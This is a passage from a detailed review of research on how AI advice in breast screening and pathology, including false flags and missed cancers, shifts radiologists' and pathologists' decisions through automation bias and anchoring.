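Readers may have become more reluctant to recall women in the second session, either because of the AI or because they were seeing the same cases again. That would produce both falls. Recalls fell less among the falsely flagged women than among the women without a correct flag. The difference is 14 points, which could be how much the false flags raised recalls during a general decline. This estimate is rough because it compares healthy women with women who had cancer. Healthy women without flags would make a better comparison, but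 the test included only six, which Taib and colleagues list as a limitation.

The false flags may have made readers more likely to suspect cancer in these women than no flag would have, while the AI as a whole made them less inclined to recall anyone. The result therefore does not prove that false flags make readers more sceptical.

### The effect of a test full of cancers

An earlier Swedish experiment with the same company's software helps explain the general decline. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used the screening mammograms of 379 women diagnosed with breast cancer within two years and 379 who were not. Three radiologists, at least two of them members of the research team, read the mammograms without AI and again with it after a six-week break. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and if either flagged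 it, they discussed it before deciding on a recall.

The mammograms came from routine screening, so Al-Bazzaz and colleagues could compare these decisions with the original ones.

| Reading of the same 758 mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Experiment, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Experiment, with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

Radiologists in the experiment would have recalled 33% of the healthy women, compared with the 2% that different radiologists had recalled in routine screening. The radiologists in routine screening could also see each woman's biopsy history and symptoms, but these differences are unlikely to account for a sixteenfold increase. Nobody told the radiologists in the experiment that half the women had cancer, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually noticed how common it was and became more willing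 to recall.

The software did not adjust in this way. It flagged women using a threshold score of 40, which an earlier study had matched to the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening. Its results moved the radiologists back towards the standards of ordinary screening, so they recalled fewer healthy women but missed more cancers.

The two radiologists changed 168 readings from positive to negative. They were right in 111 of these, but in the other 57 the woman had cancer. They changed only six readings from negative to positive, and only one of those women was healthy. The software had flagged 15 healthy women, so the radiologists had at most 30 chances to adopt a false flag. They had probably already marked many of these women as suspicious without AI, so few false flags could have created a new error.

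Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In the first, a reader's threshold for calling disease drifts towards the AI's, so false positives fall and missed cancers rise, or the reverse. In the second, the reader relies too heavily on individual suggestions, so wrong advice increases errors of every sort. The changes in Taib and colleagues' experiment look mostly like drift. Dratsch and colleagues' readers seem to have relied on individual suggestions, since they did badly overall when the AI suggested wrong categories and raised their ratings when the suggested category was too high.

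Taib and colleagues' test contained an even larger share of cancers, 40 of 60 cases. Without AI, their readers recalled 11 of the 14 women whom the AI falsely flagged, so recalls in this group could have risen by only three but fallen by as many as 11. In a screening clinic, by contrast, a reader who recalls 2% of healthy women can hardly recall fewer, so any large effect of a false flag must be an increase. The experiment therefore cannot rule out that the same flags would cause needless recalls in routine screening.

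### A score of 35 and a BI-RADS category of 4

Radiologists have to assign a BI-RADS category themselves, so they can copy one that the AI suggests. A mark with a score gives a location and a degree of suspicion, and the radiologist still has to decide what to do about it. This difference may matter most when the score is low.

The case of one of the 14 falsely flagged women in the British experiment shows how a flag could reassure a reader. The software placed three marks on her mammogram, two with scores of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious place on it without AI, but only two did with AI. A reader who was already worried about this breast may have taken a score of 35 to mean that the software had assessed the same tissue and rated it only mildly suspicious.

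The software's manufacturer set the default display threshold at 10, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI helps out with spotting interval breast cancers*. Taib and colleagues used this threshold, so they counted the woman as a false positive. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also displayed marks scoring 10 or more, but they treated only scores of 40 or more as positive, so they would have counted the same output as a correct negative. If many of the other 13 women also had scores below 40, much of the conflict between the experiments comes from their different definitions of a false AI finding.

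In the Swedish data, the software gave a score of 40 or more to 261 of the 379 women with cancer and to only 15 of the 379 healthy women. A score of 40 or more should therefore multiply the odds of cancer by about 17, while a lower score should divide them by about three. The second figure is an average that includes women with no marks at all. A score of 35 must be less reassuring than a score of 0, and it might not justify changing the odds at all.

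Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, warns that a score of 87 is not an 87% chance of cancer. Suppose readers nevertheless treat a score of 35 as a 35% probability and move their own estimate 30% of the way towards it. A reader who starts at 70% drops to about 60%, while one who starts at 5% rises to 14%. If the threshold for recall is 10%, the second reader would now recall the woman. This could explain why Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists became more suspicious on average when an AI gave a probability between 20 and 60%, whereas the British readers, who began by recalling most of these women, became less suspicious.

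Weak false flags are also more common than strong ones. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports a study in which AI wrongly classed 7,365 mammograms as intermediate risk and 3,625 as elevated risk. At that ratio, radiologists in a clinic, most of whom start with a low estimate, would see about two weak false flags for every strong one. The researchers warned that recalls would rise markedly if radiologists felt compelled to act on every intermediate result.

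A confidently stated false finding can mislead beginners. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents read written descriptions of invented breast cases, each with an AI risk percentage and a sentence interpreting it. For the benign cases, early-stage residents chose the correct management 76% of the time when the AI's estimate was accurate and 48% of the time when it wrongly indicated high risk. Advanced residents chose correctly 92% of the time even with the wrong estimate. Each percentage comes from only 25 answers, and the residents had no image to check.

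These studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of confidence. A better test would show readers the same false mark on the same healthy women's mammograms, with a score of 15 for some readers and 90 for others, chosen at random.

### Experience, difficult images and the order of reading

Experience probably explains part of the conflict. The British readers had worked in the field far longer than most of the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, where the AI pulled ratings upward least among the very experienced. False marks also had little effect on specialists in Kim and colleagues' aneurysm study. But experience can explain only why false flags do not increase errors, not why errors fell, and it did not protect the British readers when the software missed a cancer.

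Image difficulty cannot be the whole explanation either. The readers' specificity without AI was only 21%, which shows that these healthy women's mammograms looked suspicious. But the images that Bernstein and colleagues falsely labelled "Abnormal" were also difficult, and those labels increased errors. When an image is doubtful, the form of the advice may determine whether readers shift towards calling it abnormal or normal.

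The British and Swedish readers all worked without AI first, so practice or a change in mood between sessions could have contributed to the fall in recalls. But Bernstein and colleagues used the same order, and their false labels still increased errors, so a second session does not by itself make radiologists dismiss false findings. Session order cannot explain the whole difference between the British results and those of Dratsch and colleagues.

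Trust is another possible factor, since Dratsch and colleagues' readers began with ten correct suggestions, while Taib and colleagues' readers had little experience of using AI. But if Taib and colleagues' readers had simply distrusted the software, they would have ignored the absence of a mark as well as the marks. Like the readers in Alberdi and colleagues' experiment, they seem to have been reassured when there was no mark. This was a mistake in this test, because 14 of the 20 women the software did not correctly flag as having cancer had it (70%), compared with 26 of the 40 it flagged (65%).

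### What the eye tracking adds

Eye tracking can show whether readers search less thoroughly with AI or search as before and judge differently. Taib and colleagues counted fixations, the brief pauses in which the eye takes in detail. On the cancers that the software had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it. On the falsely flagged healthy women, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 seconds without it. (AuntMinnie attributes the shorter fixations to the missed cancers, but the abstract by Taib and colleagues attributes them to the false flags.)

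Both differences were statistically significant but very small. Over half a minute, the lower rate means about one fewer fixation. That alone is unlikely to explain why readers missed a third more of the cancers. They probably looked at some of the same suspicious tissue and judged it less worrying because it had no mark. However, an average over a whole mammogram could hide a larger change at the tumour.

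Taib and colleagues interpret the shorter fixations as a sign that readers reviewed false marks more quickly and superficially. However, readers took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more. The marks may have taken up extra time even when readers dismissed them, or the heavily marked mammograms may have been more complicated.

A Dutch experiment found a larger change in how radiologists searched the images. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tested 12 screening radiologists on 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer (*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 2025). Their AI also scored suspicious regions. With the AI, the radiologists' fixations covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and they looked at the cancers for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4.

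This narrower search improved the readers' ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue, raising the AUC from 0.93 to 0.97. False positives fell from 99 to 80 in 900 readings, a difference that chance could explain. The experiment did not examine falsely flagged women separately, so false flags could have caused some harm that the overall figure doesn't show. Still, the results give no sign that an accurate, scored AI makes experienced screening radiologists recall more healthy women.

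A narrower search could also help explain the British results. A reader who examines less of an unmarked breast has fewer chances to find either a cancer or harmless tissue that looks suspicious. But cancer was far more common in both experiments than it is in a clinic. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Jeremy Wolfe's editorial on the Dutch study. Wolfe, who also worked on the eye-tracking experiment with simulated CAD, put the prevalence of cancer in North American screening at about 0.4%, noted that prevalence strongly affects how people search, and called for tests of the software at realistic rates.

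Taib and colleagues advise manufacturers to concentrate on reducing the number of cancers their software misses, because human readers may dismiss false flags. Their evidence that missed cancers do harm is strong, but their evidence that readers can safely handle false flags comes from 14 healthy women, most of whom the typical reader recalled with or without the software.

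## How screening programmes treat mammograms flagged only by AI

Routine screening differs from the British and Swedish mammography experiments in the share of women who have cancer. Unlike the experiments, many screening programmes also have other radiologists review a suspicious mammogram before anyone contacts the woman.

Double reading is standard in European programmes. Two radiologists each read the mammogram, and if both consider it normal, the woman receives a negative result. If either considers it abnormal, the case can go to a consensus discussion, in which two radiologists review the images together and decide whether to recall her. British programmes call a similar step arbitration. When AI acts as one of the readers, its flags can go to the same discussion, where radiologists can dismiss a false finding before the woman is recalled.

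### AI flags at a Stockholm hospital

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of this arrangement called ScreenTrustCAD. AI software from Lunit and two radiologists read every screening mammogram, and neither radiologist could see the other's result or the AI's. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, it went to a consensus panel of radiologists. The panel saw the AI's score and its outline of each suspicious area, and knew whether either of the first two radiologists had found anything.

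Dembrower and colleagues later sorted the panels' decisions on 54,991 women by who had flagged the mammogram.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Women flagged | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
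| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34%) |

The panels at this clinic dismissed 95% of the AI-only flags. They recalled 67 women without cancer whom only the AI had flagged, or 1.2 per 1,000 women screened. They also recalled 605 women without cancer, about nine times as many, whom at least one radiologist had flagged but the AI had cleared.

In the trial's main report, adding the AI to two radiologists led to 87 more recalls and 19 more cancers found, or fewer than five extra recalls per additional cancer. Fenton and colleagues estimated 157 for early CAD. When the AI replaced one radiologist, readers flagged more women without cancer (4,711, up from 3,854), but the panels recalled fewer of them (1,295, down from 1,379).

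The panels trusted radiologists more than the AI, and probably trusted them too much. They recalled 57% of the women flagged by both radiologists but not the AI, and 39% of those flagged by the AI and only one radiologist. Yet among the women recalled, cancer was ten times as common in those flagged by the AI and one radiologist as in those flagged by both radiologists.

An AI-only flag deserved some caution, because two radiologists had already looked at the mammogram and found nothing. Dembrower and colleagues suggested in 2023 that knowing this made the panels more inclined not to recall the woman. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they later acknowledged that the signs on these mammograms may be less obvious to a radiologist. But the panels also made little use of the AI's negative results. Of the 360 women they recalled after both radiologists,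 but not the AI, had flagged the mammogram, 351 did not have cancer.

### Why a high PPV does not show that dismissed flags were cancers

The 22% cancer rate among the 86 women recalled after an AI-only flag cannot be assumed to apply to the 1,800 dismissed women, because the panels recalled the women they found most worrying. If it did apply, there would be about 400 more cancers among the dismissed women, and the whole trial found only 269.

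A panel can raise the PPV just by recalling fewer women. If the Stockholm panels had recalled 14.2% of the women with AI-only flags, as they did for women flagged by one radiologist, they would have recalled 268 women instead of 86. If none of the additional 182 had cancer, the PPV would have been 7%, even though the software and its flags were the same.

Seven per cent is still about twice the 3.4% for flags from one radiologist, so the AI's flags were probably at least as informative as the radiologist's. But part of the AI's advantage came from in situ cancers. When only invasive cancers count, Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* gives PPVs of 13% for AI flags and about 3% for flags from one radiologist.

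To find out how many cancers the panels dismissed, researchers have to wait for interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screenings. Dembrower and colleagues planned a 23-month follow-up for this, but the 2025 analysis came out before the follow-up results.

### Cancers among the dismissed flags

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres and replaced the second human reader with software from Google. Twenty-two readers then arbitrated the cases as they would at work. They saw the AI's marks on the images but no scores. The records included 39 months of follow-up, which showed which women had later developed cancer.

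The arbiters overruled the AI on 74% of the healthy women it had flagged (2,307 of 3,124). They accepted a larger share of false flags than the Stockholm panels did, probably in part because a human reader had flagged some of these women too. They also overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer at the time or developed it during follow-up.

About 4% of the dismissed AI flags were for women who had cancer or later developed it, compared with 1.6% of all women in the study. A dismissed flag indicated a somewhat higher risk, but most dismissals were of healthy women.

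Some of the other 4% of dismissals were also correct. Of the 93 cancers, 13 had been found at the original screening, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening three years later. Experts had recorded the position of the cancer for 84 of these women, and in 36 of them the AI had failed to mark it. An arbiter who dismisses a false finding is correct even if the woman has cancer. Only 48 of the 2,400 dismissed flags, or 2%, are known to have marked a cancer.

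*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports similar imprecision. The AI flagged a quarter of future interval cancers but marked the precise lesion in only 58% of those.

Arbitration also removed most of the AI's early warnings of cancer. Before arbitration, the AI and one human reader together had flagged 32% of the women with interval cancers, compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, these shares fell to 8.8% and 5.9%. Among healthy women, arbitration reduced the share flagged from 11.8% to 3.2% with AI and from 8.7% to 3.5% with two human readers, so the AI's extra false findings did not lead to extra recalls.

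### Why readers dismissed the marks

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports why readers in a working Scottish clinic dismissed AI flags. Software called Mia read the mammograms of 10,889 women. When it flagged a woman whom routine double reading had cleared, two or three senior readers looked at her mammogram again with the AI's marks visible.

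Readers reviewed 1,345 AI-only flags from Mia, recalled 55 women (4.1%) and found 11 cancers, a PPV of 20%. These percentages are close to those in Stockholm, but the rate of needless recalls was more than three times as high (4.0 per 1,000 women screened, compared with 1.2). Mia produced 124 AI-only flags per 1,000 women, and the Stockholm software produced 34. Readers in both places accepted a similar share of flags, so nearly all of the difference in needless recalls came from the number of flags.

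| Reason for not recalling | Share of the 1,290 dismissed flags |
|---|---|
| No notable change since an earlier mammogram | 53.6% |
| Benign features | 30.2% |
| Calcified blood vessel | 7.0% |
| Scar or other change from surgery | 2.6% |
| No lesion visible | 2.4% |
| Earlier tests of the same area found no cancer | 1.6% |

There were only about 31 cases in which the readers saw no lesion, so most of the false findings were misreadings of something real, like the arterial loops that software wrongly marked as aneurysms in Kim and colleagues' experiment. More than half of the dismissals depended on an earlier mammogram, which Mia did not use.

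The readers needed no more than 30 seconds for 63% of the flags, which suggests they had little trouble overriding the AI. Comparing two mammograms can be quick, but a slow-growing cancer may look unchanged between them. Of the 93 cancers that Warren and colleagues' arbiters dismissed, 75% were in women with earlier images, compared with about half of all cases arbitrated with AI. For about two thirds of those women, the arbiters said the earlier images had changed their decision. De Vries and colleagues do not yet have the three-year follow-up that would show whether the Scottish readers dismissed similar cancers.

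Distrust of the software may also have contributed. In Warren and colleagues' closing survey, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, and only two trusted it very much or not at all. Twelve considered it unreliable because it flagged too many calcifications, and 12 considered it unreliable for women with earlier images. These are sensible reasons to doubt particular flags, but a reader who applies them too broadly will also dismiss some cancers.

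### When AI reads first and a radiologist checks it

In Stockholm and Scotland, radiologists knew that colleagues had already cleared the women whom only the AI had flagged. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without this reassurance, using the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI system each marked suspicious areas as first readers.

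Four other radiologists then served as second readers. Each read all 220 cases and could accept, remove or add marks. For each reader and case, the researchers randomly chose whether the marks came from the AI or a radiologist, and whether to disclose the source. All marks appeared as the same kind of box so that their appearance would not reveal the source.

Across AI and human first readers, the results for individual breasts were as follows.

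| First reader's opinion | Readings | Second reader's final decision was correct |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | 394 | 193 (49%) |
| Missed cancer | 52 | 20 (38%) |
| Correct negative | 998 | 943 (94%) |
| Correct positive | 316 | 303 (96%) |

The second readers upheld about half of the false-positive first readings (201 of 394), whereas 4.6% of AI-only flags led to a recall in Stockholm. These readers had no earlier mammograms to consult, while in Scotland earlier mammograms settled more than half of the cases. They also worked alone, and their set of cases contained many cancers. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found that such a set makes radiologists much more willing to recall healthy women.

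The 51% is also less certain than it looks. The table implies that the first readers had an average specificity of 72%, but an even mix of AI and radiologists should average about 78%, because Sossavi and colleagues report 71.5% for the AI and 84.5% for the radiologists.

Second readers raised the specificity of the AI's readings from 71.5% to 79.5%. (The abstract gives 79.5% as if it were the AI's own specificity.) When a radiologist read first, specificity fell from 84.5% to 83.6% after the second reading. Overall, second readers corrected more false alarms from the AI than from radiologists, but the AI had made so many that a larger share of healthy women were still wrongly flagged when it read first.

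The second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false marks on large benign calcifications, 46% of those on microcalcifications, and only 21% on benign masses. Radiologists can often recognise a large calcification as harmless from its appearance, whereas a benign mass can look much like a cancer.

Two radiologists later reviewed all 304 of the AI's false findings and saw no abnormality inside the AI's box in 23 of them (7.6%). These 23 are the clearest examples of AI reporting something that is not in the image. As in Scotland, such cases were a small minority of the false findings.

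### Whether readers judge AI opinions more critically

Sossavi and colleagues found that, after adjusting for whether the first opinion was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first as when a radiologist had. They conclude that second readers were about twice as likely to correct a wrong opinion from the AI as a wrong one from a radiologist, but doubling the odds does not double the probability. If readers corrected 40% of wrong human opinions, twice the odds would mean correcting 57% of wrong AI opinions.

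This does not prove that radiologists distrust AI. The AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot, especially when it marked harmless calcifications that a radiologist would rarely flag. The second readers had also received a summary of its performance and common errors before they began.

Telling second readers who had read first is a better test of distrust, because the researchers randomised it. The correction rate was 13.6% without this disclosure and 19.1% with it (p = 0.029). The published test result is consistent with 60 and 84 corrections, each out of 440 readings, so these percentages appear to be shares of all readings, including those with no error to correct, rather than shares of errors.

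The abstract attributes the increase to knowing that the first reader was AI, but the results section attributes it to disclosing whether the first reader was AI or human. Radiologists may be more critical of an opinion when they know it came from AI, or they may make better use of any opinion when they know its source. The size of the effect is also uncertain because there were only four second readers.

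The second readers dismissed 13 correct flags, all from the AI. They knew the source in seven of these cases but not in the other six, so distrust of AI cannot be the whole explanation. The cancers were mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that badly sized boxes and distraction from so many false alarms may also have contributed. Disclosing the source made little difference to these dismissals, so it seems to have helped readers correct errors without causing them to reject many more cancers.

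### A trial of a programme designed around AI

The Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised about 106,000 women, used AI to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes how software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

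Radiologists saw the AI's score for every mammogram in the AI group. The software provided marks only for scores of 8 to 10, and radiologists first looked at the mammogram without them. Lång and colleagues restricted the marks because they might distract radiologists or cause false positives. They also hoped the scores would make radiologists less inclined to recall women with low scores and more inclined to recall those with high scores.

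The trial instructed radiologists to recall women in the highest 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously false. In the interim analysis of 80,000 women, the software put 490 in this group. Despite the instruction, radiologists recalled only 189 of them, 136 of whom had cancer, and dismissed the AI's warnings for the other 61%.

Among women in whom screening found no cancer, radiologists recalled 7.8% of those with an AI score of 10 (208 of 2,667) and 1.1% of those with lower scores. Radiologists may have recalled some healthy women because of their high scores, but high-scoring mammograms probably also looked more suspicious.

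The overall false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, with 617 women without cancer recalled in the AI group and 614 in the control group. The AI group's slightly higher recall rate therefore came almost entirely from women with cancer. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group to read.

The final results confirm this. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. Each group had about 53,000 women, so the data would be hard to reconcile with a rise of more than about two needless recalls per 1,000 women.

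Screening with AI did not appear to miss more cancers. Doctors diagnosed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a difference that chance could explain. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it.

MASAI is good evidence that a programme can use AI without harming more healthy women through false alarms. It is much weaker evidence that false flags do not mislead individual radiologists, because most women in the AI group had one reader instead of two. Lång and colleagues note that single reading tends to produce fewer false positives. False AI findings could therefore have caused some needless recalls while the absence of a second reader prevented a similar number. The readers were also mostly experienced. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to rely on the AI too much if it proves safe.

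Results from routine use in Germany are similar. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* estimates 37.4 recalls and 6.7 cancers found per 1,000 women screened with AI, compared with 38.3 recalls and 5.7 cancers without it. About 31 women per 1,000 were therefore recalled without cancer being found when AI was used, and about 33 when it was not. The study was not randomised, so these figures depend on statistical adjustment for differences between the groups.

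An AI flag can lead to harm that false-positive rates do not measure. In MASAI's interim analysis, radiologists found 60 in situ cancers with AI and 38 without it. Some in situ cancers would never cause symptoms, so a woman may have treatment she does not need. The AI's finding still counts as a true positive, because a biopsy confirms the cancer.

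## Pathologists and wrong AI advice on tissue slides

A false AI finding on a mammogram normally leads to a biopsy before anyone treats the woman for cancer. The pathologist who examines the biopsy may also use AI, and a mistake at this stage is harder to catch. If the pathologist accepts an incorrect AI result that benign tissue is malignant, the patient may have surgery or radiotherapy for cancer they don't have.

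Pathologists examine very thin slices of tissue, usually stained with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin. Many laboratories now scan these slides. In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* (Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues, 2020), each pixel covered 0.25 micrometres, so one centimetre of tissue was 40,000 pixels long, more than any screen can show at full detail. A pathologist therefore searches at low magnification and zooms in on anything suspicious, and can easily miss a cancer half a millimetre wide.

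Pathologists also estimate quantities, such as the percentage of cells that belong to a tumour, so wrong advice can shift their estimate by a little or a lot. When they are unsure whether tissue is malignant, they can order immunohistochemistry, which uses antibodies to colour particular proteins. They can also cut more slices from the same sample or ask a colleague. Unlike a woman recalled from breast screening, the patient usually doesn't have to come back for these checks.

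### How far the AI pulls an estimate

Laboratories need to know the percentage of tumour cells in a sample because a DNA test can miss a mutation when too much of the DNA comes from healthy cells. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage, the laboratory may test an unsuitable sample and wrongly report that the tumour has no mutation. The patient's doctors may then choose the wrong treatment.

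The experiment by Rosbach and colleagues had 28 participants, of whom 25 were pathologists and 15 had more than 15 years of experience. The software showed its estimate beside the image, along with an example of a tumour cell and of a normal cell. Participants could also display coloured dots on the cells the software had counted.

With AI, participants' average error fell from about 14.4 to 12.0 percentage points. The minimum for direct DNA sequencing is 25%, and in 67 of the 560 readings with AI, participants switched to the AI's side of that threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these readings and gave up a correct judgement in 38. Those 38 are about 7% of all readings with AI, which Rosbach and colleagues report as the rate of automation bias. Chance could explain why harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones, but the lower average error did not guarantee better decisions at the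 threshold.

To measure anchoring, the pull of the AI's number on the participant's, Rosbach and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model:

estimate with AI = constant + a × own earlier estimate + b × AI's estimate + personal offset

The personal offset accounts for people who habitually estimate high or low. The weights a and b show how closely the final estimate followed each of the two numbers.

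| Estimates included | Weight on own estimate (a) | Weight on AI's estimate (b) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| AI closer to the truth than the participant had been | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| AI further from the truth than the participant had been | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| No time limit | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Ten-second countdown | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Suppose that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells. A pathologist correctly estimates 20%, and the AI then reports 50%. The weights for advice worse than the participant's own estimate, with that model's constant of 2.2, predict the following answer:

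2.2 + (0.64 × 20) + (0.30 × 50) = 30%

The pathologist has resisted most of the AI's error but has still crossed the 25% cutoff. A colleague who started at 10% and moved to almost 24% would have shifted further without crossing it, so the 7% rate would not count this change.

Participants gave much more weight to good advice (0.74) than to bad (0.30), which suggests that they could often tell the two apart. But some of this difference would probably have appeared without any AI. Someone whose first estimate was far from the truth tends to do better on a second attempt, which also brings them closer to the AI's advice when that advice is right. The participants may therefore have been less discerning than these weights suggest.

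### Time pressure and experience

For half the images, participants had a ten-second countdown. The image blurred after three quarters of that time, but participants could still answer after the countdown ended.

Harmful changes were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280 readings each. The resulting answers were an average of 27.8 points from the truth under time pressure and 19.4 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, but with only 19 answers in each group and a wide spread in both, chance could easily explain the difference. In an earlier report of the same data, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) also found that participants moved further towards the AI in the harmful changes they made under time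 pressure. That comparison uses the same 38 answers.

The evidence that hurried participants relied more on the AI in general is stronger, because it comes from nearly all of the 560 readings. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer), average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the countdown (p = 0.017). But people are also less consistent when they hurry, so a rushed first estimate is less accurate at predicting the same person's answer two weeks later. Its weight in the model would therefore fall even if the AI's influence had not changed.

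Relying on the AI under time pressure may also be sensible. The countdown raised participants' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points when they worked alone, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 when they had the AI. A hospital that is short of pathologists could reasonably accept some anchoring in return for smaller errors, provided that the software is more accurate than a rushed guess.

More experienced participants relied on the AI less. The estimated difference between those with more than 15 years of experience and those with fewer than five was about 0.18 on the same scale, but only two participants had fewer than five years. Participants who were confident when working alone also relied on the AI slightly less, while those who felt confident when using the AI relied on it more, so confidence is a poor sign that a pathologist has checked the AI's answer.

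### When the AI repeats the pathologist's mistake

An AI that makes the same mistake as the pathologist can remove the doubt that might have led the pathologist to look again, even though it creates no new error. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues call this false confirmation in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which appeared at a conference in 2025. The paper describes 28 participants with the same mix of ages and experience, and the same set-up of 20 images, so it seems to be another analysis of the same experiment rather than independent evidence.

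The analysis covers estimates that were more than five points wrong both before and after the participant saw the AI's answer.

| AI's estimate | Readings | Weight on own estimate | Weight on AI's estimate | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 15 points of the participant's, and wrong in the same direction | 78 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 3.87 |
| More than 15 points away | 139 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 3.24 |

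When the AI made a similar error to theirs, participants gave its estimate more weight than their own earlier estimate and were more confident in the result. For example, if the true percentage is 40%, a pathologist who estimates 60% and then sees an AI estimate of 65% will probably stay near 60% and become more confident in it.

The difference in weights is weaker evidence than it looks because of how the researchers chose the readings. When the AI disagreed with participants and was right, those who adopted its answer ended up close to the truth, and the researchers excluded their readings. The second row therefore contains a disproportionate number of readings in which participants resisted the AI. It is also hard to separate the influence of two numbers within 15 points of each other.

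The finding of higher confidence is easier to believe, although participants and AI may also agree more often on images that look easy. Some extra confidence is reasonable when a second opinion agrees with the first, but it becomes dangerous when both tend to be wrong about the same images, as Agarwal and colleagues found with radiologists and AI.

Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to strengthen false confirmation, but the link between the AI agreeing with participants and participants accepting its advice became slightly weaker. They suggest that hurried participants followed the AI whether or not it agreed with them. They also describe an experiment on recurring ear infections in which physicians almost never changed a wrong diagnosis that an AI had confirmed. These cases made up two thirds of the errors in that experiment, but many would presumably have been errors without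 AI too.

All of these estimates concern how much tumour a sample contains, so they do not show what a pathologist does when AI reports tumour in benign tissue. An experiment on mitotic figures (dividing cells) comes somewhat closer. Rosbach and colleagues write that the experimenters deliberately added false labels and that experts failed to reject a significant number of them.

### Wrong advice about the type of liver cancer

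Kiani and colleagues tested AI advice by asking eleven pathologists to look at slides from 80 patients and decide whether each patient had hepatocellular carcinoma or cholangiocarcinoma, the two most common cancers that start in the liver. The distinction matters because a liver transplant is an accepted treatment for hepatocellular carcinoma but often unsuitable for cholangiocarcinoma. The pathologists read every slide with and without AI, at least two weeks apart.

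The AI was right in 84% of readings. The table shows how often the pathologists were right.

| Tumour | Without AI | With AI, when it was right | With AI, when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades 1 and 2, which still resemble the original tissue | 92% | 98% | 65% |
| Grade 3, which hardly resembles it | 76% | 95% | 31% |

With wrong advice on a grade 3 tumour, the pathologists were right less than half the time, so many of them must have followed the AI. Comparing this result with the column without AI could overstate the harm, because that column covers all the slides, and the ones the AI got wrong were probably harder than average. A regression that compared the same slides with and without AI avoids this problem. In that analysis, wrong advice cut the odds of a correct diagnosis to about a quarter of what they were without AI. A pathologist who would otherwise be right 90% of the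 time would then be right about 69% of the time.

The effect held at every level of experience, including among specialists who diagnosed these cancers in their daily work. With brain aneurysms, by contrast, false marks hardly affected the most experienced radiologists. This may be because a neuroradiologist can disprove a mark by following the artery, while a pathologist cannot determine the type of a poorly differentiated liver cancer from any single feature on a standard slide.

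The size of the harm is uncertain because the pathologists chose which part of the tumour the AI analysed. A pathologist who had already misread the slide might have chosen a misleading part, so pathologists' errors may have caused some of the AI's mistakes. The pathologists also lacked the immunohistochemistry, blood tests and scans they would use in practice.

Overall, accuracy rose from 89.8% without AI to 91.4% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Kiani and colleagues also report a significant improvement among nine of the pathologists. They left out two who had recently finished training and did not fit any of the experience groups. The accuracy of those two fell from 97% to 93% with AI.

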